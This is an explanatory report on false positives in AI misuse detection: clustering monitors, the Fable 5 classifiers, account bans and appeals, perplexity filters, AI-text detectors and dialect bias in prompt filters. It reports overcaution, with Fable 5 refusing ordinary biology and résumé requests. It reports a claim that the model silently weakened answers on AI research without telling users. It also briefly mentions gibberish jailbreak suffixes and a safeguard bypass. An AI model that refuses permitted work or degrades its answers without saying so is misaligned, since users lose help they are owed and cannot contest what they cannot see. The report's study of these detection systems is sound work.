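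Like an anomaly detector, Clio learns without examples of abuse, but it doesn't calculate an anomaly score. Analysts decide which clusters of conversations look suspicious. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Because Clio compares meanings, it also grouped messages worded differently enough to evade a search for repeated text.

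Tamkin and colleagues warned that Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it misses rare ones even when a single case could do great harm. An analyst using Clio would be less likely to notice the pharmacist working alone than one using an outlier detector, but also less likely to notice a lone abuser.

The clusters also show that normal use varies with language. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for elderly people. Economic theory, anime and manga came up more often in languages other than English. A detector whose baseline came mainly from English conversations would overestimate how rare these subjects are. They are unlikely to look dangerous, but a harmless subject that sounds like a dangerous one could also be more common in some languages than in others.

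Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, which flag individual conversations. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so differences in average concern scores accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

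The researchers found several kinds of false positive in clusters that the classifiers flagged often but that raised little concern. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted advice on their résumés, perhaps because résumés contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security or networking, and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers had false negatives too, flagging only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes and often missing sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation.

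The random sample includes conversations that the classifiers did not flag, which a review of flagged cases would miss. But the researchers treated the concern score as the truth, although it came from another language model made by the same company. If Claude and the classifiers both misclassified harmless Luganda text as threatening, they would agree and the comparison would not reveal the error. The averages could also hide a problem within a cluster, for example if the classifiers flagged résumés in one language far more often than in others. Clio records the language of each conversation, so Anthropic could make the same comparison by language.

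Banning everyone in a suspicious cluster would also ban harmless people, and Anthropic stated in 2024 that it took no automated enforcement action based on clusters alone. According to the company's summary, *Clio* (2024), it was then still extending Clio to all its enforcement systems. The fingerprinting and coordination tools that Anthropic announced in February 2026 extend this kind of monitoring across accounts. The company did not say at the time whether they build on Clio or whether a person reviews each flag before a ban.

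### When the flagged group is a profession

Security questions caused trouble again after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5's safeguards include supervised classifiers that check every request for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Complaints began within days. *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who wrote that Fable 5 had flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user reported that the model wouldn't help edit an application security architect's résumé, a request that combines two of the false positives Clio had exposed in 2024. Individual complaints can't establish how often this happened, but a benchmark result suggests the problem was widespread. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards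 cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the safeguards triggered in nearly all of them, that would add only about two percentage points to the overall rate, even though biologists could hardly use the model.

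Biologists' experience may have been close to that. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged intentionally launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it described a similar "safety margin" for cybersecurity, which deliberately covers requests that are probably harmless and was much larger than in any earlier launch. Amazon researchers still found a way around these safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

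Anthropic knew that biologists' questions were mostly harmless and set the boundary to block them anyway, so these false positives, unlike many in the outlier experiments, don't come from a shortage of data on a small group. More data on biologists would help a classifier distinguish safe questions from dangerous ones, but Anthropic would still have to decide how wide to make the margin.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The improvement was mainly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. A large fall in the total can leave the most affected group no better off. If professional research had accounted for 10 of every 100 fallbacks and all 10 continued, it would account for 10 of the remaining 15. The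 pharmacist may or may not benefit, since a question about an overdose could count as clinical work or as toxicology.

Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block it. Anthropic does intend to block professional virology, so a blocked virologist is not a false positive by this definition. If a false positive means a flag on a harmless person, most blocked virologists probably are false positives, and Anthropic's figures leave them out.

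Users could see most of these interventions. But Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, at launch, weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. AI researchers could not contest a flag they didn't know about, and complaints would have been a poor guide to how often the model weakened its answers.

Anthropic found that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. The company also offers a verification program that gives life scientists access to some Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The program resembles a separate threshold for one group and has a similar weakness, since an abuser can try to pass as a member.

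Anthropic has evidence that people try to obtain access under false identities. One reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers used an account it had created with a randomly generated email address. A customer used the account to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block the work, which had both medical and dangerous uses. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such fields, and that safe access will require information about the account and the institution behind it. That is a reasonable response, but the question of whose normal counts then applies to users' paperwork instead of their text. A university scientist in the United States can probably prove their professional identity to an American company more easily than a pharmacist in Kampala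 can.

### Locked out by mistake

Losing an account harms a user more than having a question blocked. On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account. As Sharma (2026) reported in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Noah had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, and Google suspended the account during an identity check. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI.

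Google replied that the suspension was a mistake, unrelated to AI use, and was caused by an automated system that looks for hijacked accounts, "the same way a bank monitors for fraudulent account access". Google did not say which signals had triggered it. Noah said it was a secondary account. If it was rarely used, the system may have had little normal behavior to compare with, but this is a guess. Nothing in the case suggests that Noah's language, country or profession played a part.

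The case does show how much a user can lose to a false positive when one account controls many services. Google says it normally responds to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity by warning the user and disabling only that service, but its anti-hijacking system can close the whole account. Noah regained access within a day, after millions of people had seen the post and a Google DeepMind employee had promised to help. Sharma pointed out that most people in the same position have only the appeal form. Google has since promised to let more users recover suspended accounts by text message, which should help people whose phone number still works.

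OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records an incident of nearly three hours on June 5, after which OpenAI restored the users it had incorrectly suspended. The log doesn't give the number of users affected or the cause.

In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026), an American living in the Baltics, describes waking before most Americans and appealing a ban before OpenAI acknowledged that a mass suspension had been a mistake. According to the post, OpenAI rejected the appeal and support staff would not reopen it, while people who had waited got their accounts back. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed the case by hand. An outsider can't tell who is right. Both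 sides agreed, however, that support staff could not reverse a final decision, so a wrongly rejected appeal can stand even after the company corrects the mistake that prompted it.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic (2026) publishes the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. The latest figures cover the first half of 2026. The rest of the table comes from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions, except for the percentages, which are calculated from the counts.

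| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but its detectors may have become less accurate, the company may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or a single faulty mass ban may have inflated the number of overturned bans.

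The counts give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of the total, but more than 96% of bans were never appealed. Many of those accounts probably belonged to resellers and spammers who opened new ones. Others may have belonged to harmless people who didn't know how to appeal or didn't think it worthwhile. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic overturned appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. That is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, although reviewers can also uphold a wrongful ban. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of harmless accounts, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

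The totals also include bans for reasons other than harmful use. Anthropic bans people for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, so banning a harmless student who connects from one of them can be correct under its rules. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's reversal rate of 11% is lower, but this doesn't show that its bans are more accurate, because most platform decisions concern posts rather than whole accounts.

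OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. Separate reports under the Digital Services Act cover users in the European Union. They break down some measures, such as government orders, by member state, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI says it uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human review, and promises to reverse its action when an appeal succeeds.

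Anthropic does not break down its ban, appeal and reversal counts by language or country. No AI provider appears to publish false positive rates by language, country or profession, and outsiders cannot calculate them without access to both the accounts the detectors flagged and those they passed. The closest disclosure is OpenAI's statement, in its EU report for 2024, that a new version of its moderation model, a supervised classifier, had improved in 98% of the languages tested, with much of the gain outside English. The classifier could still make more mistakes in those languages than in English.

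European law may make more detail public. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on August 31, which places it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

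## Text judged by how predictable it is

Anthropic's account monitoring looks at how customers behave. Other systems score the text itself, by how well a language model can predict it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear into a measure of how surprising the text is to that model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

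perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The negative natural logs average 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. For a phrase with the probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is 2.65 and the perplexity is about 14.1.

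How predictable a text appears depends on the model as well as the text. The same Luganda sentence would be rated less predictable by a model trained on little Luganda than by one trained on Ugandan newspapers.

### One score, two opposite tests

Perplexity can serve as an ordinary anomaly score. In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), a language model learns from a computer system's normal logs, and the detector treats any new entry whose perplexity exceeds a threshold as a possible attack. Some prompt filters also flag text with high perplexity, because certain automated attacks on AI models contain strings of gibberish. But a prompt filter's baseline is usually the text its language model learned from, which may differ greatly from the service's own harmless traffic.

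Some detectors of AI-written text apply the opposite test and flag text that fits the baseline too well. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest of these detectors, which treats a high average log probability, and therefore a low perplexity, as a sign of machine authorship because language models tend to produce probable words. A prompt filter with a perplexity threshold of 10 would flag the second phrase above, while a writing detector that flagged everything below 5 would flag the first.

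The pharmacist in Kampala could have trouble with both. If the pharmacist writes English with a small set of familiar words, a report for a journal might have suspiciously low perplexity. Their prompts in Luganda might have suspiciously high perplexity.

### The 2023 study of learners' essays

The best-known evidence on writing detectors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They tested seven detectors on human-written essays, 91 for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the eighth-graders' essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, which suggested that they were flagged because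 the learners used a limited range of words.

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native. The average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, so the learners' essays passed as human more often after an AI had edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the schoolchildren's essays, their false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. Vocabulary evidently had a large effect on these detectors' results.

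The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups also differed in age and in what they had to write. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), which concerns Russian text, makes the related point that part of a gap between groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. For example, an exam essay follows a fixed form regardless of who writes it.

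### Does the gap persist?

The gap persists in many openly available detectors, though it is usually small. The best evidence on the leading commercial detectors shows no gap, but there is much less evidence on them.

These commercial products are supervised classifiers. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes Pangram as a trained neural network, and GPTZero is also trained on examples of human and AI writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran both on applications to an American master's program in public policy. Essays from before ChatGPT's release are almost certainly human, so flags on them count as false positives. Among applicants from that period, GPTZero labeled at least one essay as AI-written with high confidence for 0.8%, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence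 of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

The result is strong because it comes from real essays with real consequences. But GPTZero wrongly flagged fewer than 60 applicants, so a modest gap between groups could have gone unnoticed. Applicants to a selective program probably also write better English than most learners. The low rates apply only to the label "AI". When Isley and colleagues also counted essays labeled "mixed", Pangram's false positive rate rose to between 6% and 12% of applicants, depending on the year.

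Detector companies also report small gaps between native and non-native writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin said after the 2023 study that it found a significant difference only in texts under 300 words. Pangram compared its own detector with Turnitin's on longer texts. It reported that Turnitin's false positive rate was 1.4% for second-language English and 1.3% for native English, while its own was 0.02% and zero. Both companies have an interest in these results. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) independently tested overall accuracy on 1,992 human passages, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. The three commercial detectors they tested had false positive rates of at most 2.4% in any genre, while an older open detector wrongly flagged between 31% and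 78%. Jabarian and Imas did not break the results down by the writers' language background.

In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) reports evidence in the other direction. Pratama tested GPTZero and two other detectors on scholarly abstracts and found trade-offs between accuracy and bias that disproportionately affected non-native speakers and certain disciplines. Unlike Isley and colleagues, Pratama included abstracts that AI had edited for readability, so the two studies partly measure different things.

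Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison between English learners and other students, in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. All the students wrote persuasive essays, so the groups are much more alike than in the 2023 study. After adjusting for perplexity, length and the students' other characteristics, ten detectors were significantly more likely to flag learners, two were significantly less likely, and four showed no significant difference.

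With so many essays, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so Stowe and colleagues also calculated how much of each regression's explanatory power came from learner status, and considered 5% or more meaningful. Only four of the ten detectors reached that threshold. Two of those four did worse than guessing in a separate test of telling human essays from AI ones, which makes them unsuitable for students' essays anyway. Desklib, the most accurate detector, showed almost no gap. Still, adjusting for perplexity may understate the problem. If learners are flagged more often because their writing is predictable, the adjustment removes part of the effect that harms them.

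Stowe and colleagues also found that detectors were much more likely to flag non-white learners than white learners, and that this gap was larger among men than women.

### Errors, polish and formal prose

Learners do not always draw fewer flags when their English becomes more native, although Liang and colleagues' explanation suggests that they would. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) draws on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, most from before ChatGPT, and the versions corrected by an editing company's native-speaking editors. With the writer and content held constant, editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE from 17% to 8%. Detectors that relied directly on token probabilities tended to score the edited versions as more machine-like.

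The two findings are compatible because a learner's writing may contain many common words, which make a text more predictable, and many grammatical mistakes, which make it less so. Enriching the vocabulary therefore lowers predictability, while correcting the grammar raises it.

The 13 detectors in Park and colleagues' study had false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100% on the same human manuscripts from before ChatGPT. All four detectors based on simple token statistics flagged nearly everything. The rates were this extreme partly because the researchers rescaled every score and applied one threshold of 0.5 to all 13 detectors. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show whether non-native writers fared worse.

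Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that fluent writers of formal prose are most at risk of having their work mistaken for AI text. Correcting the grammar of a learner's essay raised its AI score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the increase for writing that was already fluent. One detector, at its default threshold, flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students and 34% of a sample of professional journalism. Learners' essays were easier to tell apart from AI text. Smirnov found the same pattern for predictable human writing in Chinese and in Python code.

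The mathematics helps to explain this. To judge whether an AI wrote a text x, a detector should compare two probabilities:

Λ(x) = p(x | AI) / p(x | human)

An AI may be likely to write a given formal sentence, but a careful person may be about as likely to write it. The ratio of the two likelihoods is then near 1, and the sentence is weak evidence either way. A detector that uses perplexity alone has a rough measure of how likely an AI is to write the text, but no measure of how likely a person is to write it. Smirnov found that two methods that correct for this, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, did not score formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing. Even a detector that uses the full ratio needs some estimate of how people write, and an estimate based on American journalists would be a poor fit for learners.

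Smirnov goes further and argues that the problem cannot be fully solved. The detectors recognized text from unfamiliar AI models largely by its predictability, so removing that signal also removed much of their ability to generalize. When set to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, one detector also flagged 69% of formal human writing from an unfamiliar source. None of the 56 deployed detectors Smirnov examined both generalized well and avoided flagging formal human writing. This result is hard to reconcile with the low false positive rates that Isley and colleagues measured for GPTZero and Pangram, since admissions essays are usually formal too. Extensive training on human writing may reduce the problem much further than Smirnov's experiments suggest.

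A university could instead set separate thresholds. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single pooled threshold gave very different false positive rates for different kinds of text, and concluded that a group such as non-native writers needs its own calibration and test. It also recommended against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

### Writers who use AI to correct their English

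People who write in a second language have more reason to ask an AI for corrections, so even a detector with equal false positive rates can burden them more. One exchange of letters concerns short articles in a dermatology journal by authors in the United States and three Asian countries. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, noted that detectors classed 97% to 100% of the originals as human. After an AI polished the articles for readability, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, reported that this held regardless of the authors' language background. Du and Koga cautioned that an American address does not reliably show that someone is a native speaker.

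The commercial detectors also flag text that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero 38% to 49%. These flags are correct if a journal forbids all use of AI, but if it allows help with grammar, the detectors are flagging people who have done nothing wrong, and non-native writers are likely to be overrepresented among them.

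### Filters that flag surprising prompts

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) still has the most useful measurements of prompt filters. The researchers tested a defense against attacks in which a program adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request. The basic filter calculated the perplexity of the whole prompt, and a second version checked it in windows of ten tokens. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter would let all of those through.

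Both versions caught nearly all the attacks in the standard test. The researchers then ran them on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for evaluating language models. Each of five language models calculated the perplexities in turn.

| Model that calculated perplexity | Harmless prompts flagged, whole prompt | Harmless prompts flagged, ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11% | 15% |
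| Falcon | 3% | 4% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 16% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 2% |
| MPT | 8% | 7% |
| Average | 6% | 9% |

The prompts were the same, so the choice of model alone changed the whole-prompt rate by a factor of about four. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one harmless prompt in ten. They suggested that a flag could instead trigger other defenses or contribute to a wider search for malicious users. The models are old and small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to a present-day service.

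Harmless prompts in unusual formats are probably at greater risk of being flagged. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies attacks hidden in material such as emails, says that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity. It adds that no single threshold is likely to suit every topic and that false positives could be high, but this is a warning, not a measured rate for each format.

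Jain and colleagues did not report false flags by language, and no published test of this kind of filter appears to do so. Languages that the model predicts less well should draw more of them. If a model gives each token of a Luganda prompt half the probability it would give the tokens of an equivalent English prompt, the perplexity doubles, and the pharmacist's ordinary questions could exceed a threshold that hardly any English speaker reaches. An operator could set a separate threshold for each language or format without collecting personal details, since software can usually recognize both from the prompt. But the operator would need enough harmless Luganda prompts to set the Luganda threshold.

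## Dialect speakers and the filters on image generators

Unlike perplexity filters, most content filters are supervised classifiers, but they too can flag harmless writing in a dialect more often than the same content in standard English. A classifier may misclassify any text unlike its training data, in which case dialect speakers face the same problem as with an anomaly detector. Or it may have learned to treat particular features of a dialect as signs of harm.

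### Hate-speech classifiers in 2019

Early evidence suggested that classifiers learn to associate dialect with offensiveness. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labeled. The classifier marked 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users.

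The classifier was still more accurate on African American English, at 94% against 88%. The crowdworkers had labeled most of the collection offensive, and African American English especially often, so a classifier that applied that label often usually agreed with them. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the classifier favored speakers of the dialect.

The labels were part of the problem. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers, three quarters of them white, whether tweets could offend anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for tweets in African American English was 0.55, but fell to 0.44 when the workers knew the likely dialect.

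*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. One classifier labeled 17% of tweets by likely speakers of African American English offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by users whose language was typical of white Americans. Nobody had checked which tweets were really abusive, so these are flag rates, not error rates. Comparing only tweets that shared a keyword reduced the gap in most cases but didn't remove it.

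These classifiers are long out of date, and researchers soon found ways to reduce the bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect abuse while suppressing signals of African American English, and substantially cut false positives with little loss of performance. But the problem outlasted the early systems. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six well-known tools, controlling for grammar and meaning, and found bias in most of them. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, English has more training data than any other language, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the trouble with one of its dialects, and what classifiers learn from the data matters too.

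### Five dialects and three text filters

Image generators also rely on filters that check users' prompts. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested how such filters handle dialect. They started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,216 asked for harmful images, such as gore, drug crime or pornography, and the other 2,400 described ordinary scenes of animals, food, homes, people, landscapes and vehicles.

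The language model GPT-5.4 rewrote every prompt in five varieties of English: African American English, Chicano English (influenced by Spanish), colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. This produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with a standard English version, so a filter that treats the two versions differently is probably reacting to the wording. To check that the rewriting had preserved the meaning, the researchers had a second model translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. A third model judged that 98% of the translations had the same content as the originals.

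The three text filters in the audit look for harmful content rather than departures from normal use, so none of them is an anomaly detector. NSFW-T is a small supervised classifier that anyone can download. LatentGuard converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags the prompt if the embedding is close enough to any of a set of harmful concepts. OpenAI's moderation service is a proprietary classifier that scores text for several kinds of harm.

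| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
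| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's false positive rate nearly tripled on Chicano English and doubled on African American English, but it hardly changed on Indian English and fell by half on Jamaican English. One harmless prompt described an unmade bed with an open laptop on it. Its score rose from 0.07 in standard English to 0.69 in African American English, past the threshold of 0.5.

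Even in standard English, NSFW-T flagged about one in six harmless prompts, far too many for a busy service. An operator would have to raise the threshold, and Kim and colleagues did not report the size of the gaps at a higher threshold.

LatentGuard's false positive rate more than doubled on African American and Singaporean English but fell on Chicano and Indian English. It also caught 52% of harmful prompts in African American English, compared with 37% in standard English. The researchers call this higher rate over-flagging, but flags on harmful prompts are correct detections and don't add to the false positive rate.

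OpenAI's service flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety. This is reassuring, but the counts are too small to detect a modest gap between varieties, and scenes of food and landscapes are easy for a filter to classify. The audit didn't include harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's request for a picture of a wound.

The service missed more harmful prompts in dialect, and its detection rate fell significantly for every variety except Indian English. It also caught 24% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, against 32% in standard German, and 25% in Egyptian Arabic, against 28% in Modern Standard Arabic. Its detection rates may be low overall because the researchers counted logos, cartoon characters and political figures as harmful, which a general moderation service may not be meant to block. The lower detection rate in dialect doesn't lead to extra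 flags for harmless speakers, but it makes the filter slightly easier for abusers to get past.

Some language models err in the same direction. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open chat models refused fewer requests written in African American or Singaporean English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models, which score a chat model's possible answers during training. The reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer when the text was in African American English. When a request for a partner's phone PIN was in standard English, one model scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the request was in African American English.

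### Misspelled prompts as a control

NSFW-T might flag dialect prompts only because they differ from its training text. To test this, Kim and colleagues made the standard prompts equally unusual without adding dialect.

The researchers embedded each pair of prompts with CLIP, a model that many image generators use to interpret text. They then measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Harmless prompts in African American English had an average similarity of 0.69 to their standard versions.

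Next, a program replaced, deleted and swapped random letters in the standard prompt and measured how similar the damaged version was to the original. If the damaged version was closer to the original than the dialect version was, the program tried a higher error rate, and if it was further away, a lower one. It kept halving the range of possible rates until the two similarities were within 0.005 of each other or it reached a limit on attempts. The researchers repeated this with five sets of random errors and averaged the filters' responses.

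If unfamiliarity caused the extra flags, a filter should flag the misspelled prompts about as often as the dialect ones. The table shows the change in false positive rate relative to standard English, in percentage points.

| Variety | NSFW-T: dialect | NSFW-T: matched typos | LatentGuard: dialect | LatentGuard: matched typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
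| Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Indian | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

The simple anomaly explanation, that prompts score higher because they are far from standard English, fails for NSFW-T. Misspelling a harmless prompt hardly changed its chance of being flagged, even when the errors moved it as far from the original as the Chicano version was. Something else in the Chicano and African American prompts raised their scores.

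Harmless prompts in African American and Jamaican English were about equally far from the standard versions, with similarities of 0.69 and 0.67, yet NSFW-T flagged 32% of one group and 8% of the other. An operator therefore couldn't use how unusual a dialect is to predict how this filter would treat it. The pharmacist in Kampala might write prompts in Ugandan English, which the audit didn't cover, and the results for Indian or Jamaican English would be a poor guide to how the filter would treat them.

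LatentGuard's results fit the researchers' conclusion less well. Typos matched to African American English raised its false positive rate by 3.1 points, which could account for most of the dialect's 4.3-point increase. Typos also explain part of the fall in OpenAI's detection rate, including 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost on Jamaican English. Unfamiliarity may therefore contribute to some of these errors, but it can't explain why LatentGuard flagged Chicano and Indian English less often than standard English.

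The control also doesn't show which features of the dialect prompts NSFW-T reacted to. The standard harmless prompts were mostly lists of photographic keywords, which GPT-5.4 often turned into casual speech. In a prompt about a skateboarder, "dynamic jump trick" became "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. People say "and stuff" in many kinds of English. Li, the filter's developer, trained it on 14,317 Reddit posts to recognize text that is "considered inappropriate and unprofessional" (*Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*). NSFW-T may therefore have reacted to informality as much as to dialect. A third version of each prompt, in casual standard English, would have helped separate the two.

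The control also relies on CLIP to match distances, and other models measure distance differently. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared dialect and misspelled text using a different embedding model. In one dataset of machine-generated dialect, every dialect version was closer to standard English than any of the misspelled versions. In a set of real tweets, however, African American English was further from its standard paraphrase than text with a few swapped or inserted letters. So two prompts that are equally unusual to CLIP may not be equally unusual to the filter under test.

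Yang also found that in 93% of paired problems with the same content, language models were less certain of the next token in African American English than in standard English. A perplexity filter might therefore flag the dialect more often, even though unfamiliarity doesn't explain NSFW-T's errors.

### Guardrails inside the image generator

Kim and colleagues also audited two guardrails that act during image generation, running both on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image generator. PromptGuard adds a learned sequence of numbers to the embedded prompt to steer the generator away from harmful content. Safe Latent Diffusion adjusts the image as it forms.

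Neither guardrail issues flags, so the researchers measured over-censorship indirectly. They counted a harmless prompt as over-censored if the guardrail made the image a much worse match for the standard English description. By this measure, PromptGuard over-censored 20% of harmless prompts in standard English, 40% in Indian English and 50% in Chicano English, with the other dialects in between. Safe Latent Diffusion stayed at or below 1% in every variety.

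The measure is rough, because a change of style or a badly drawn image can lower the match without any censorship. PromptGuard also did worse on all five dialects, including the Indian English that NSFW-T handled normally. The researchers did not run the typo control on PromptGuard, so unfamiliarity could still explain its results.

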